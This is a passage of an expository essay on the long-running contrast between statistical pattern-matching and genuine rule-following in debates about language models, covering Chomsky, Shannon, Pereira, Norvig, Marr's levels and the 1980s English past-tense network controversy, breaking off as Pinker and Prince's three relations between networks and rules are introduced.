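# Mere statistics or a real algorithm: a recurring contrast in arguments about AI

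## What it means to call a machine statistical or algorithmic

Since the 1950s, people who argue about machines that learn have contrasted following real rules, or running a real algorithm, with only reproducing statistical regularities in the examples the machine's builders gave it. An algorithm in this sense is a finite procedure that gives the right answer for every input in its range, including new inputs. Critics often call reproducing regularities "pattern matching". Linguists argued over the contrast when they compared word counts with grammars, and psychologists took it up again over the small neural networks of the 1980s. Today it comes up mostly in disputes about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and it has been used both by people who think AI is overrated and by people who think it is dangerous.

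### The usual form of the argument

The argument against the machine generally runs like this:

Premise 1: The system is only statistics.

Premise 2: Statistics is not reasoning (or understanding, or agency).

Conclusion: The system does not reason (or understand, or act as an agent).

In The Atlantic's *What happens when people don't understand how AI works* (2025), Tyler Austin Harper called language models "impressive probability gadgets" that produce text "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about the next word, and wrote that they will never understand anything. The statistician Cosma Shalizi starts from a more exact premise in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (published under the initials CRS, 2025), which describes language models as "parametric probability models of symbol sequences". These are formulas with adjustable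 numbers, which engineers set so that the formula gives a large body of text the highest probability it can. Shalizi infers that the models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and do not reason or plan, and compares the fear of runaway AI to nightmares about library card catalogues going feral. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) draws a narrower conclusion from a similar premise. It describes a language model as an implicit Markov kernel (a function from the present state, here the text so far, to probabilities for the next state) and argues that standard definitions of reasoning do not fit such a function.

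These versions share a first premise, but people use them to deny different things, so a reply to one may not answer the others. For example, a chess program searches ahead through possible moves, which is planning of a sort, but hardly anyone thinks it understands chess.

These arguments can also differ in strength. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a critical survey of them, separates claims of superfluity from claims of exclusion. Suppose a chatbot reports that it is conscious. On a superfluity argument, the report is no evidence of consciousness, because training text full of people describing their experiences already explains it. On an exclusion argument, that statistical explanation also rules out consciousness. A superfluity argument therefore removes a reason to think the chatbot is conscious but gives no reason to think it isn't. The three-line argument above needs a claim of exclusion,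 but people often support it with considerations that establish only superfluity.

The philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, object to the step from one premise to the other, which they call the Redescription Fallacy. A critic commits it by redescribing a system in humbler terms and concluding that it must lack some capacity. By the same reasoning, a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain cannot think because it is a collection of firing neurons. Millière and Buckner allow that the argument works if the critic also shows that nothing fitting the humbler description could have the capacity. That further claim needs substantial support, and the word "only" in the first premise tends to obscure the need for it.

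### Networks and language models

A language model is a system that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. The simplest kind, the n-gram model, does so by counting. A trigram model looks at the last two words and nothing earlier:

P(next word | last two words) = count(last two words + next word) / count(last two words)

The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the unfinished sentence "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...". A trigram model scores "green" or "clear" by how often each follows "so beautifully" in its text collection, and does not use the earlier words about the water and the pond. The chapter's sample from a trigram model of Jane Austen includes the words "cried he, with a smile of associating and now and then I bowed". Each run of three words is plausible, but the passage as a whole is meaningless. Longer contexts soon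 exhaust the data, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words already allows 125 trillion triples, most of which no one has ever written.

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example of a network that takes in the pixels of a dog photograph at the bottom and produces the breed at the top. Programmers choose the number of layers and the arithmetic of the units, but training sets the weights, which start out random. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion weights.

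In training by prediction, a network is given text with the next word hidden and must predict that word. Given "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", it should give "deserved" or "expected" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. At first its guesses are no better than chance. A separate program compares each guess with the word that really came next and computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that word. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. The program then works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the penalty, and changes each weight slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions the network predicts well. The procedure doesn't specify how the network should arrive at its predictions.

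Like an n-gram model, a modern language model predicts what comes next in a text, but it uses a large neural network called a transformer. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; GPT-4, as Millière and Buckner note, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". A transformer can use thousands of earlier tokens to make each prediction, while a trigram model uses only the previous two words. Its central mechanism, self-attention, weighs the earlier tokens as the network processes each new one, so a noun several sentences back can affect how the network represents the word "it". The top layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

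A model fresh from this training only continues whatever text it receives. Kelsey Piper tested GPT-2, a small, old model of this kind, for The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. She gave it the words "who was the president in 1880", and it added "and the first president ever to resign under fire in his final year". To make a chatbot, engineers train the model further to follow instructions. They also have people rank alternative answers, train a second model to predict the rankings, and adjust the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Many current systems are reasoning models, which have had still more training and write out intermediate text before they answer.

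### Three meanings of "statistical"

Piper concluded that prediction is only the first stage of training, and that writers who describe chatbots as guessing likely words are wrong. A reader replied beneath the article that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage, and that later training only shifts the distribution of their predictions. Each has a point, because Piper was describing how engineers train a chatbot, while the reader was mostly describing the form of its output, which is still a list of probabilities. The word "statistical" can apply to the training, the output, or what the system computes between input and output. Neither description settles whether that computation is statistical.

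The form of a machine's output is weak evidence of whether the machine is statistical or algorithmic. One could rebuild a pocket calculator so that, after "47 + 38 =", it assigned probability 1 to "85" and 0 to everything else. Its output would then be a probability distribution, but it would still be doing the same arithmetic. Similarly, any machine that moves from each state to exactly one next state is a Markov kernel whose probabilities are all 0 or 1.

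Knowing how a network was trained does not settle whether it is statistical or algorithmic either. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which networks learned the right answers to millions of data points that researchers had labelled at random. No principle connected the data with the labels, so the networks can only have memorised them. Yet networks trained by similar methods also give correct answers to inputs that were not in their training data, which memorisation alone cannot explain. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander gives the example of a child who learns to add partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Afterwards the child carries the one without thinking about prediction. The example shows that a system trained by prediction can work in some other way, though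 Alexander admits that it oversimplifies how children learn, and it is not evidence that any given language model has learned to add.

Defining a language model as a probability model that engineers fit to text describes its training and output, and Shalizi says that his version of the argument "does not depend on these details of their innards". But whether a system reasons or plans seems to depend largely on its innards. A defender of Shalizi could reply that reasoning requires beliefs or aims, which no way of computing probabilities supplies. That may be true, but the argument then rests on a claim about beliefs and aims, and calling the system statistical adds little to it.

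### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr supplied a vocabulary for this in *Vision* (1982), and both sides still use it. Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing machine, using a supermarket cash register as the example.

The computational level concerns what the machine does and why. The cash register adds prices because shoppers expect a bill to follow certain rules. Buying nothing should cost nothing. Changing the order of the goods or paying for them in two piles should not change the total. Returning an item should refund its full price. Marr points out that addition is the only operation that meets all these conditions.

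The level of representation and algorithm concerns how the machine adds. The designer must choose a way of writing numbers and a procedure that suits it. With ordinary numerals, one can add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum exceeds 9. Roman numerals need a different procedure, and even a single system of numerals often allows several.

The level of implementation concerns the physical parts. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same algorithm as the register, in neurons instead of transistors. Marr also mentions a computer that two engineers built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set. It ran a standard algorithm for never losing at tic-tac-toe.

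When people ask whether a network is "really" running an algorithm, they are mostly asking about the middle of Marr's three levels. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that this level adds an account of how the parts are organised to produce the result. The same parts arranged differently would do something else. In a neural network the arrangement depends on the weights, which nobody wrote. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that talk of black boxes is mystification, because people designed and built these networks and know their structure, their purpose and the function they are supposed to approximate. All that is true, and nothing about a network need be mysterious, but structure belongs to Marr's bottom level, and purpose and target function to the top,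 so knowing them leaves the question about the middle level open.

### Fitting a rule and following one

The philosopher W. V. Quine (1970) discussed a related problem about people in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*. He imagined two grammars of English that permit exactly the same sentences. One Danish school teaches its boys English from the first grammar and another uses the second, and the boys all end up speaking the same way. Both grammars fit every boy's speech, in that they describe it correctly, but each guides only the boys who learned from it. A falling stone likewise fits the law of falling bodies without being guided by it.

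Quine held that a rule guides speakers only if they know it and can state it. Noam Chomsky and other linguists argued for a middle case, in which native speakers follow rules they have in mind but cannot state. Quine asked what could count as evidence for this. If two grammars permit the same sentences, no list of acceptable sentences can favour one over the other. The evidence would have to come from some further behaviour, such as a readiness to turn one sentence into another in certain ways. King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports that most scholars think Chomsky answered the objection, but disagrees with them.

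Quine's test gives strange results for machines. A cash register cannot state the rule for carrying, although its makers built it to apply that rule, while a language model can state the rule whether or not it adds that way. A test that Jaakko Hintikka attributes to Ludwig Wittgenstein seems more useful here. It requires some physical expression of the rule to play a part in the process. An ordinary computer program passes because its instructions are stored in memory and control the processor. With a neural network, someone has to search the weights for anything that plays the same role.

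### Three ways to add

Suppose three machines can each add any two numbers from 0 to 99 correctly, and each is given 47 + 38.

One machine adds two numbers from 0 to 99 using a lookup table. The table has 10,000 entries, one for each pair of numbers, and to add 47 and 38 the machine finds the entry for that pair and reads off 85. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a conversational machine that works the same way, with a good reply stored in advance for anything a judge might say. Philosophers call it Blockhead, and Millière and Buckner report a consensus that it would not be intelligent, however well it talked.

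Another machine adds in columns. To add 47 and 38, it adds 7 and 8, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 and writes 8. Each column has two digits, each with ten possible values, and a carry of 0 or 1, so the machine needs only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases.

The remaining machine uses two heuristics, simple rules that each narrow down the answer. One roughly estimates that the sum is in the eighties. The other uses the final digits of the two numbers, 7 and 8, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Only 85 satisfies both.

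At Marr's top level the machines are alike, since the rules of addition fit all of them. They differ in how they handle larger numbers. For numbers up to 999, the table needs a million entries, while column addition still needs only 200 cases. The final-digit heuristic still works unchanged, but the estimate must come within a few units of sums that now run to 1,998. The machines would also make different errors when they broke down, and Marr thought such differences were among the best clues to which algorithm a system uses. A misprint in the table makes one sum wrong. A column adder that stops carrying gets 47 + 38 wrong but 42 + 36 right. A poor estimate for 47 + 38 gives 75 or 95, with the last digit still correct, but an answer of 75 would not by itself reveal the method, because a forgotten carry also produces it.

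Column addition is the obvious candidate for real addition, but it also depends on a small table, because nothing in the procedure explains why 7 and 8 make 15. The heuristics can also be made exact. To add 47 and 38, the method rounds each number to the nearest multiple of five, giving 45 and 40, and looks up their total, 85. Rounding moves each number by at most 2, so the true sum lies between 81 and 89. The final digits, 7 and 8, show that the sum must end in 5, and 85 is the only number in that range that does. With 441 stored sums of rounded numbers and a table of 100 pairs of final digits, the method is correct for all whole numbers from 0 to 99, so over that range it meets the definition of an algorithm.

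Requiring real addition to work for numbers of any length would exclude a cash register with a fixed number of digits, and requiring the method that children learn at school would exclude a computer that adds in binary. Researchers can look inside a language model to see how it adds, but knowing its method doesn't settle which of these requirements it ought to meet.

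## Statistics against grammar in the study of language, 1948 to 2018

### Shannon's approximations and Chomsky's two sentences

Linguists first encountered the n-gram model as a by-product of communications engineering. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, studied how much engineers could shorten messages by using the regularities of a language. Telegraph operators already used the shortest signal, a single dot, for E, the most common letter in English. Shannon treated any source of messages as a process that produces symbols one at a time, with probabilities that can depend on the preceding symbols.

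To show how near such a process could come to English, Shannon made a series of samples by hand. In the first, every letter was equally likely. Later samples matched the frequencies of single letters, then of pairs and triples of letters, and then of words. In the last sample, each word depended on the one before. To make it, he opened a book at random and copied a word, then turned to another page, read until the same word came up, copied the word after it, and repeated the search with the new word. The result includes the words "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which Shannon thought "not at all unreasonable". He stopped at pairs of words because the labour of the next stage would have been enormous. He concluded only that a sufficiently complex process of this kind could represent a source of messages well enough for his theory, and was not arguing against grammar.

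Some people went further and suggested building a theory of linguistic structure on such approximations. In *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), Chomsky gave two separate arguments meant to rule this out.

One of them concerns memory. In English, "if" requires a later "then", and "either" requires a later "or", and speakers can nest such sentences without any fixed limit. A machine with a finite number of states can keep track of unmatched words only through its current state. Chomsky showed that m nested dependencies require at least 2^m states, so any finite machine has too few states for some English sentences. He considered the reply that sentences have a maximum length. A finite machine could then produce them all, but its grammar would be little better than a list, like the lookup table for addition.

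Chomsky's other argument uses a pair of sentences, which became famous when he repeated it in *Syntactic Structures* (1957):

(1) Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.

(2) Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Chomsky assumed that neither sentence, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English. A statistical model would therefore have to reject both for the same reason. But English speakers read (1) aloud with the intonation of an ordinary sentence, and (2) with a falling tone on each word, as if reading a list. So (1) is grammatical and (2) is not, and Chomsky concluded that whether a sentence is grammatical has nothing to do with how probable it is.

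Against raw counts the argument works. A model that looks one word back computes the probability of (1) as

P(colorless) × P(green | colorless) × P(ideas | green) × P(sleep | ideas) × P(furiously | sleep)

and estimates each factor after the first from counts, as any n-gram model does. If "colorless green" has never occurred, that factor is 0 and so is the whole product. Sentence (2) gets 0 in the same way. Longer contexts only make this worse.

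### Pereira's calculation

Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, pointed out that Chomsky had assumed, without saying so, that a probabilistic model must give zero probability to anything absent from its sample. Models based on raw counts do this because they fit the accidents of the sample too closely. Statisticians correct for it by smoothing, which moves a little probability from events in the sample to events outside it. I. J. Good had published one such method, which he and Alan Turing devised, in 1953.

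Smoothing removes the zeros, but it is not enough to separate Chomsky's sentences if, as he assumed, every pair in them is new. The two sentences contain the same five words, and a method that spreads the spare probability without regard to kinds of word has almost no reason to prefer one order. The model also needs some information about which words behave alike. Pereira supplied it with 16 hidden classes. The present word x makes each class c more or less likely, and each class makes each next word y more or less likely:

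P(y | x) = sum over all classes c of P(c | x) × P(y | c)

Suppose, as an invented example, that there are only two classes, A and B. "Colorless" leads to A with probability 0.9 and to B with probability 0.1, and "green" has probability 0.001 under A and 0.00001 under B. Then P(green | colorless) is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.00001, or about 0.0009, even if nobody has ever written the two words together. The numbers for "colorless" come from the words that follow it in the text, and the numbers for "green" from the words that precede it. A program can learn them without anyone labelling the classes. It starts with rough values, estimates which class probably linked each pair of words in the text, adjusts the values, and repeats. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a full table of pairs has 2.5 billion entries, while 16 classes need about 1.6 million, so the model is much less able to memorise chance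 pairings.

Pereira fitted this model to newspaper text and found:

P(Colorless green ideas sleep furiously) / P(Furiously sleep ideas green colorless) ≈ 2 × 10^5

The grammatical sentence came out about 200,000 times as probable as its reversal. A much smaller advantage at each step can produce a ratio of that size. Ignoring the first word, an average advantage of 21 to 1 over the four steps is nearly enough, since 21^4 is 194,481.

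Chomsky's much-quoted sentence might have appeared in the newspapers, so Norvig (2011), in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, repeated the test on books from 1800 to 1954. He used a cruder model, with smoothing and no classes, and still got a ratio of about 10,000 to 1. Norvig, then at Google, also reported that every two-word part of the sentences had occurred somewhere, so Chomsky's factual assumption was wrong too, at least for pairs.

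These results refute the claim that every statistical model must treat the two sentences alike. They do not show that "grammatical" means "probable". As Norvig noted, a model can also assign both sentences an extremely low probability compared with "Effective green products sell well". A cut-off low enough to include (1) would presumably also include many ungrammatical strings of common words. Lau, Clark and Lappin explored in 2017 whether the probabilities of word strings could still support an adequate theory of grammar, and Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues replied in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* (2018). The matter was thus still in dispute sixty years after Chomsky's book.

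Pereira's model also doesn't answer the argument about memory, because it still uses only the previous word to predict the next. Norvig conceded this argument but objected that the fault is one of word chains, not of probability. In "She never, ever, ever, ever fiddles with electrical equipment", the verb must agree with "she" however many times the speaker repeats "ever", and a model that uses only the last few words will fail once "she" is no longer among them. A probabilistic context-free grammar, for example, has rules for building phrases out of smaller phrases, each with a probability. It handles nested sentences, and engineers can estimate its probabilities from text. Such a grammar is both statistical and rule-based, and Pereira hoped for models of roughly this kind, in which grammar limits the possibilities and statistics fits them to the data.

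### The statistical turn in speech and translation

Engineers drew the contrast for more practical reasons. The mathematician Warren Weaver proposed statistical methods for machine translation in 1949, but, as Millière and Buckner recount, these at first lagged behind systems with hand-written rules. Early machine translation as a whole also fell short of its promise. *Commercial Applications of Natural Language Processing* (Church and Rau, 1995) describes a boom that began with a public demonstration in 1954 and ended in 1966 with a sobering report by a committee called ALPAC. A contributor to *Letters to the Editor* (1990) in the journal Computational Linguistics recalled that people took the report as a scientific finding that machine translation was not feasible, a consensus that lasted almost a generation.

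Statistics suited speech recognition well. A recogniser has to choose between possible transcriptions of a noisy recording, such as "ice cream" and "I scream". It can score each one by how well it accounts for the sound and how probable the words are in that context, then pick the one with the best combined score. A grammar that only sorts sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical helps little when both candidates are grammatical. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM applied similar methods to translation, using collections of translated text to estimate how the words of one language correspond to those of another.

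The researchers who led this revival did not expect it to take over the field. Church (2011) recalled in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* that "all we wanted was a seat at the table". But by 1996 the linguist Steven Abney could joke that anyone at the field's main banquet who couldn't talk statistics risked being mistaken for kitchen help. Norvig switched to statistical methods after about 14 years of trying to make logical rules work, and said he had seen nobody switch the other way.

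Church thought the turn to statistics had gone too far. He described a pendulum that swung towards data in the 1950s, towards rules in the 1970s and back to data in the 1990s, and asked whether it would return to rules in the 2010s. The easy gains from simple methods were running out, and translation researchers were already turning to syntax to capture links between distant words. In *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, Church and Liberman (2021) later cautioned against such a neat sequence, because inventions from outside the field had also driven the changes.

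The next such invention was the large neural network, and the field did not return to rules. In his blog post *A computational linguistic farce* (2017), Pereira wrote that counting methods had done much better on their own benchmarks than in real life, because they could not apply what they learned about one word to similar words. Researchers had tried class-based models, the kind that had answered Chomsky, but these were either ineffective or required too much computation. Neural networks then overtook counting in language modelling and later in translation. A network represents each word by a long list of numbers, and training gives similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts. What the network learns about "Tuesday" therefore largely applies to "Thursday" too. Chomsky had been right that raw counts generalise badly, but a different kind of statistics solved the problem.

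Neural network researchers then used the contrast to argue against symbolic rules. In Noema, the psychologist Gary Marcus recalls a 2015 article in which Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called for replacing the rule-based manipulation of symbols with operations on large vectors. When Marcus published an essay in 2018 defending a continuing role for symbols, LeCun dismissed it as "mostly wrong". According to Marcus, LeCun later conceded that human-like AI would need to manipulate symbols, and the remaining disagreement was mainly over whether engineers should build in that ability or let networks learn it.

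### Prediction and explanation

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Leo Breiman asked his fellow statisticians, in effect, whether a statistical model that predicts well has explained anything. According to Norvig, Breiman estimated that 98 per cent of statisticians belonged to a "data modeling" culture, which assumes that nature follows a fairly simple formula, such as a straight line with some noise, and uses data to estimate the numbers in it. The other 2 per cent belonged to an "algorithmic modeling" culture, which uses complex methods to find whatever function best predicts new data and does not expect the function's form to match the process in nature.

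Breiman objected to the habit of drawing conclusions about nature from a model that might fit nature badly. Several formulas often fit the same data about equally well, in which case the fit cannot show which is true. Breiman's terms are almost the opposite of the usual ones. His "algorithmic" models are the opaque predictors that critics of AI call mere statistics, while traditional statisticians use simple formulas that are supposed to mirror the real process. Later large neural networks are algorithmic models in Breiman's sense, whatever procedures they turn out to run.

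Chomsky criticized the statistical approach at a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary in 2011. When Steven Pinker asked him about the success of probabilistic models, Chomsky answered that the field had adopted a notion of success new to science: "It interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data." He had earlier argued that statistical models must fail, but now he objected that their success would not count as understanding.

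Norvig replied that description and explanation have always gone together in science, and that a short rule can seem insightful but be wrong. He tested "I before E except after C" on a trillion words of English. "I before E" alone was right 79 per cent of the time, and adding the exception lowered that to 75 per cent, because words like "science" and "ancient" make CIE nearly three times as common as CEI. A table of letter sequences would predict spelling far better, though Norvig agreed that it would give no concise insight into how spelling works.

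Another of Norvig's examples seems to support Chomsky more than Norvig intended. When n Supreme Court justices all shake hands, there are n × (n − 1) / 2 handshakes. A table of ten entries, for 0 to 9 justices, gives the same answers. Norvig counted the formula and the table as one theory, and thought that any preference between them must rest on other grounds. But he observed that the formula is more useful if Congress adds a justice. The table has no entry for ten people, but the formula gives 45 handshakes. Someone who wants to know why the numbers come out as they do has good reason to prefer the formula, even when both predict perfectly.

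Norvig also credited Shannon's intellectual descendants with several trillion dollars a year in revenue and Chomsky's with well under a billion. That comparison appears to leave out programming languages. *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (Veres, 2022) notes that John Backus drew on Chomsky's grammars when he devised a notation for the syntax of programming languages. *On the Compatibility of Generative AI and Generative Linguistics* (2024) credits Chomsky's early work with founding formal language theory, a branch of computer science.

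Veres also uses programming languages to challenge the step from prediction to explanation. Neural networks write working code without being given its grammar. If their success with English showed that English has no underlying grammar, their success with code would show that code has none either, which is false because programmers wrote that grammar down. The argument shows that a network's success with a language doesn't prove the language has no rules. But it gives no reason to think that English has such rules, since nobody designed English that way.

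### Chomsky on large language models

Large language models produce fluent, grammatical English, which a reader of the 1957 argument would not have expected from a statistical model. Piantadosi, a critic of Chomsky, argues that the models have learned grammar without the methods that some linguists insisted were necessary. Chomsky responded, in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, that such models do just as well with "impossible systems", meaning artificial languages that no human could learn, and so reveal nothing about language.

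Strohmaier, in *LLMs and Human Cognition*, at first thought the complaint about such models had completely reversed, from learning too little to learning too much. He later concluded that both complaints rest on the same two assumptions: that the way people acquire language reveals how they process it, and that acquisition depends on innate abilities that narrow the possibilities in advance. If so, a model that learns any pattern leaves out what most needs explaining, which is why children learn human languages from so little evidence. Norvig had already remarked in 2011 that probabilistic models include deterministic ones as a special case, so a valid objection would have to be that probabilistic models can express too much.

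Chomsky's 1956 paper offers support for Strohmaier's reading. In it, Chomsky required a grammar to separate clear cases such as (1) and (2), but called this only a weak test for the grammar of a single language. He also wanted grammars to be "revealing" about how people use and understand sentences, and he wanted a general theory that would work for every language. Pereira's model passes the weak test for one pair of sentences and was never meant to meet the other requirements. Still, Chomsky wrongly predicted in 1957 that statistical models would fail the weak test.

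The later argument also has weak points. Strohmaier notes that transformers have theoretical limits on what they can learn, so "any pattern" is too strong. He also questions whether learning and processing have to go together, since a language model might learn English quite differently from a child, from vastly more text, and still process a finished sentence in a partly similar way. He has come to think that people rely on statistical matching more than Chomsky allows.

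The disputes therefore concern several different questions. Pereira and Norvig showed by calculation that a statistical model can prefer (1) to (2). Engineers built systems and found out which methods recognise speech and translate best. Neither kind of result shows how people process sentences, which is a question for psychology. Norvig himself wrote that nobody proposes word chains as a serious model of human language. He and Chomsky disagreed mostly about what a science of language should explain, and better predictions alone could not have settled that.

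## The dispute over a network that learned English past tenses

Psychologists took up the contrast over a much smaller part of language, the past tense of English verbs. Children usually start with a few very common past forms, such as "came", "got" and "went". Most of these are irregular, and children mostly get them right. Later, when they know many more verbs, they begin to say "comed" or "bringed", sometimes for verbs they used to get right, and these errors take years to fade. Jean Berko found in 1958 that children who accept "rick" as a made-up verb tend to give its past tense as "ricked". They can't have memorised that form, so many researchers concluded that they had learned a rule.

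Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, agreed that rules describe how children speak, but thought that a child's head need not contain a statement of those rules. A honeycomb gets its regular shape from the forces between balls of wax pressed together, and no part of it contains a description of that shape. To show that verbs could work the same way, Rumelhart and McClelland built a pattern associator, a network that maps input features to output features by learned connection strengths. It took in the sounds of a verb's stem and produced the sounds of its past tense. The paper became a chapter of a 1986 book that did much to launch connectionism, which explains thought by networks of simple units with weighted connections.

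### How the network coded and learned a verb

The network's units are either on or off and have no order, so what each unit represents must include information about the order of the sounds. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore split each word into overlapping triples of sounds. With # for the edge of a word and A for the vowel, "came" becomes #kA, kAm and Am#. But 35 sounds allow 42,875 triples, even without counting word edges. With one input unit and one output unit for each triple, the network would need about two billion connections, and it would learn nothing about a new triple from a similar one.

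They solved both problems by using features of sounds. They classified every sound on four dimensions, such as where in the mouth the speaker makes it and whether the vocal cords vibrate. Each unit stood for a triple of features, for example "interrupted consonant, vowel, interrupted consonant". That unit turned on for both "came" and "map". Each triple of sounds turned on 16 units, so "came" turned on at most 48. The program also turned on many units that matched the word except in one of the two outer features. This blurring helped the network apply what it learned about one verb to similar verbs. The network had 460 input units and 460 output units, with 211,600 connections between them, and every weight started at zero.

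To produce a past tense, each output unit i adds up the weights on its connections from the input units that are on:

net_i = sum over all input units j of a_j × w_ij

Here a_j is 1 if input unit j is on and 0 if it is off, and w_ij is the weight of its connection to unit i. The output unit then comes on with probability

P(unit i is on) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net_i − θ_i) / T))

where θ_i is the unit's threshold and T, which was 200 for the verbs, controls how random the result is.

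In training, the program compares each output unit with the correct past tense. If a unit is off and should be on, the program adds 1 to its weight from every active input unit and subtracts 1 from its threshold. If the unit is on and should be off, the program does the reverse. If the unit is correct, the program changes nothing. Suppose 99 input units are on and an output unit's weighted sum equals its threshold, so that it comes on half the time. If it is off when it should be on, one correction raises the difference between the sum and the threshold from 0 to 100, and the probability that the unit comes on rises from 0.5 to about 0.62.

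Many English verbs end in a voiceless sound like p or k and add a t sound in the past tense, as in "helped" and "walked". Training on each of these verbs strengthens the network's connections from the units for a final voiceless sound to the units for an added t. This makes the network more likely to add a t to similar verbs it wasn't trained on, even though no unit stands for a verb, an ending or a rule.

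### How the errors rose and fell

Rumelhart and McClelland trained the network in two stages. They first ran it through ten very common verbs ten times. Eight of these were irregular, including "come", "give" and "go". They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and ran it through all 420 another 190 times.

By the end of the first stage the network did well on both kinds of verb. As soon as the new verbs came in, it started to favour forms like "gived" over "gave", and it did so until about the thirtieth pass. The correct irregular forms then slowly recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. Children's errors follow a similar course, which the network reproduced without a separate mechanism for rules.

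A miniature network of eight input and eight output units shows why this happens. Each input is a set of three numbers: one from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The regular pattern keeps the first two numbers and swaps 7 with 8, so 2 4 7 becomes 2 4 8. The one exception, 1 4 7, stays as it is. The network was first trained on only the exception and one regular case, and soon got each output unit right about 90 per cent of the time. After ten rounds with all 18 cases, it was wrongly changing the 7 in the exception to 8. All the cases share the same weights, and 17 of the 18 were pushing those weights towards the swap. Once the network made few errors on the regular cases, they caused few corrections, and the exception could gradually change the weights. After 500 rounds the network got nearly everything right.

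The harder test used 86 rarer verbs that the network had never met. A separate program turned the output features back into words and gave each candidate word a strength between 0 and 1, and Rumelhart and McClelland counted those above 0.2. The results for the 72 regular verbs among them were:

| Candidates above 0.2 | Verbs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct form | 48 | |
| The correct form and at least one other | 12 | "mailed" (0.38) and "membled" (0.23) |
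| Only wrong forms | 6 | "slept" for "slip" |
| None | 6 | "jump", "soak" |

The network's designers emphasised that its candidates included the correct form for 60 of the 66 verbs for which it produced any. Their critics counted 24 failures in 72 verbs. If only the strongest candidate for each verb counts, the network got 55 of the 72 right, or 76 per cent. It also learned some smaller patterns among the irregular verbs, and gave "wept" almost the same strength as "weeped".

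### The objections of Pinker and Prince

*On Language and Connectionism*, by Pinker and Prince (1988), was the most detailed criticism of the model and included the 24 failures. Rumelhart and McClelland had defended the model by pointing out that Berko's children gave regular past tenses for invented verbs only 51 per cent of the time. Pinker and Prince replied that such experiments underestimate what children know, and that any adult can give the past tense of "soak". The reply seems right, because the network had finished training and was supposed to have reached the adult stage.

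They argued that the network produced no output for "jump" and "soak" because nothing in it stood for "any verb stem". The rule "add -ed to a stem" applies whatever sounds the stem contains. The network could only connect particular sound features with other features, so it might produce no output for a new verb that shared too few features with the training verbs.

The network also represented words only by their sound, so it could not give different past tenses to verbs that sound the same. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same, but their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung". In baseball, a batter whose hit is caught in the air has "flied out", although a bird "flew". Pinker and Prince explained that the baseball verb comes from the noun "fly", and verbs made from nouns take the regular ending.

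Other objections concerned the triples. The Australian language Oykangand has the words "albal" (straight) and "albalbal" (ramrod straight), which contain the same set of triples, so the code represents them identically. The network could also learn to reverse every word, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as it could learn to leave every word unchanged, although no human language forms words by reversal. Chomsky later made a similar complaint about large language models.

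The strongest objections, at least to the model as psychology, concerned the two-stage training. Regular verbs made up 20 per cent of the first set and 80 per cent of the second, and this sudden change caused the model's errors. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that they had exaggerated the change, but argued that a child's vocabulary also grows explosively. Pinker and Prince checked this against records of several children's speech and found that about half of the children's verbs were regular at every stage, including when errors like "bringed" began. Plural nouns are a further difficulty. Even common nouns nearly all have regular plurals, yet one of the children, Adam, said "feet" nine times in the recordings before he first said "foots".

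They suggested that children may at first not realise that "came" is the past tense of "come", and so have no pairs of forms from which to learn a pattern. In the network, "ated" is a mixture of "ate" and "eated", but they thought that children mistake "ate" for the stem and then correctly add "-ed". Mistaking "went" for a stem would likewise account for "wenting". Stan Kuczaj found support for this explanation in an experiment: when he gave children the right stem and asked for the past tense, such errors almost disappeared.

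Pinker and Prince's most general point was that the rise and fall of errors does not favour networks over rules. They sketched a learner that makes a very narrow rule from each verb it hears. From "tip" and "tipped" it gets "add t after p", and from "walk" and "walked" it gets "add t after k". It then merges the two into one rule for a wider class of sounds. A rule gains strength with every verb that fits it, and when the regular rule becomes strong enough, the learner says "speaked", even if it used to say "spoke". They offered this only as an illustration, but it shows that frequency and competition can produce such errors in a system made entirely of symbolic rules, so we can't infer from the errors alone which kind of system a child has.

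### Three relations between networks and rules

Pinker and Prince also asked what it would mean for a network to do without rules, and described three possibilities.

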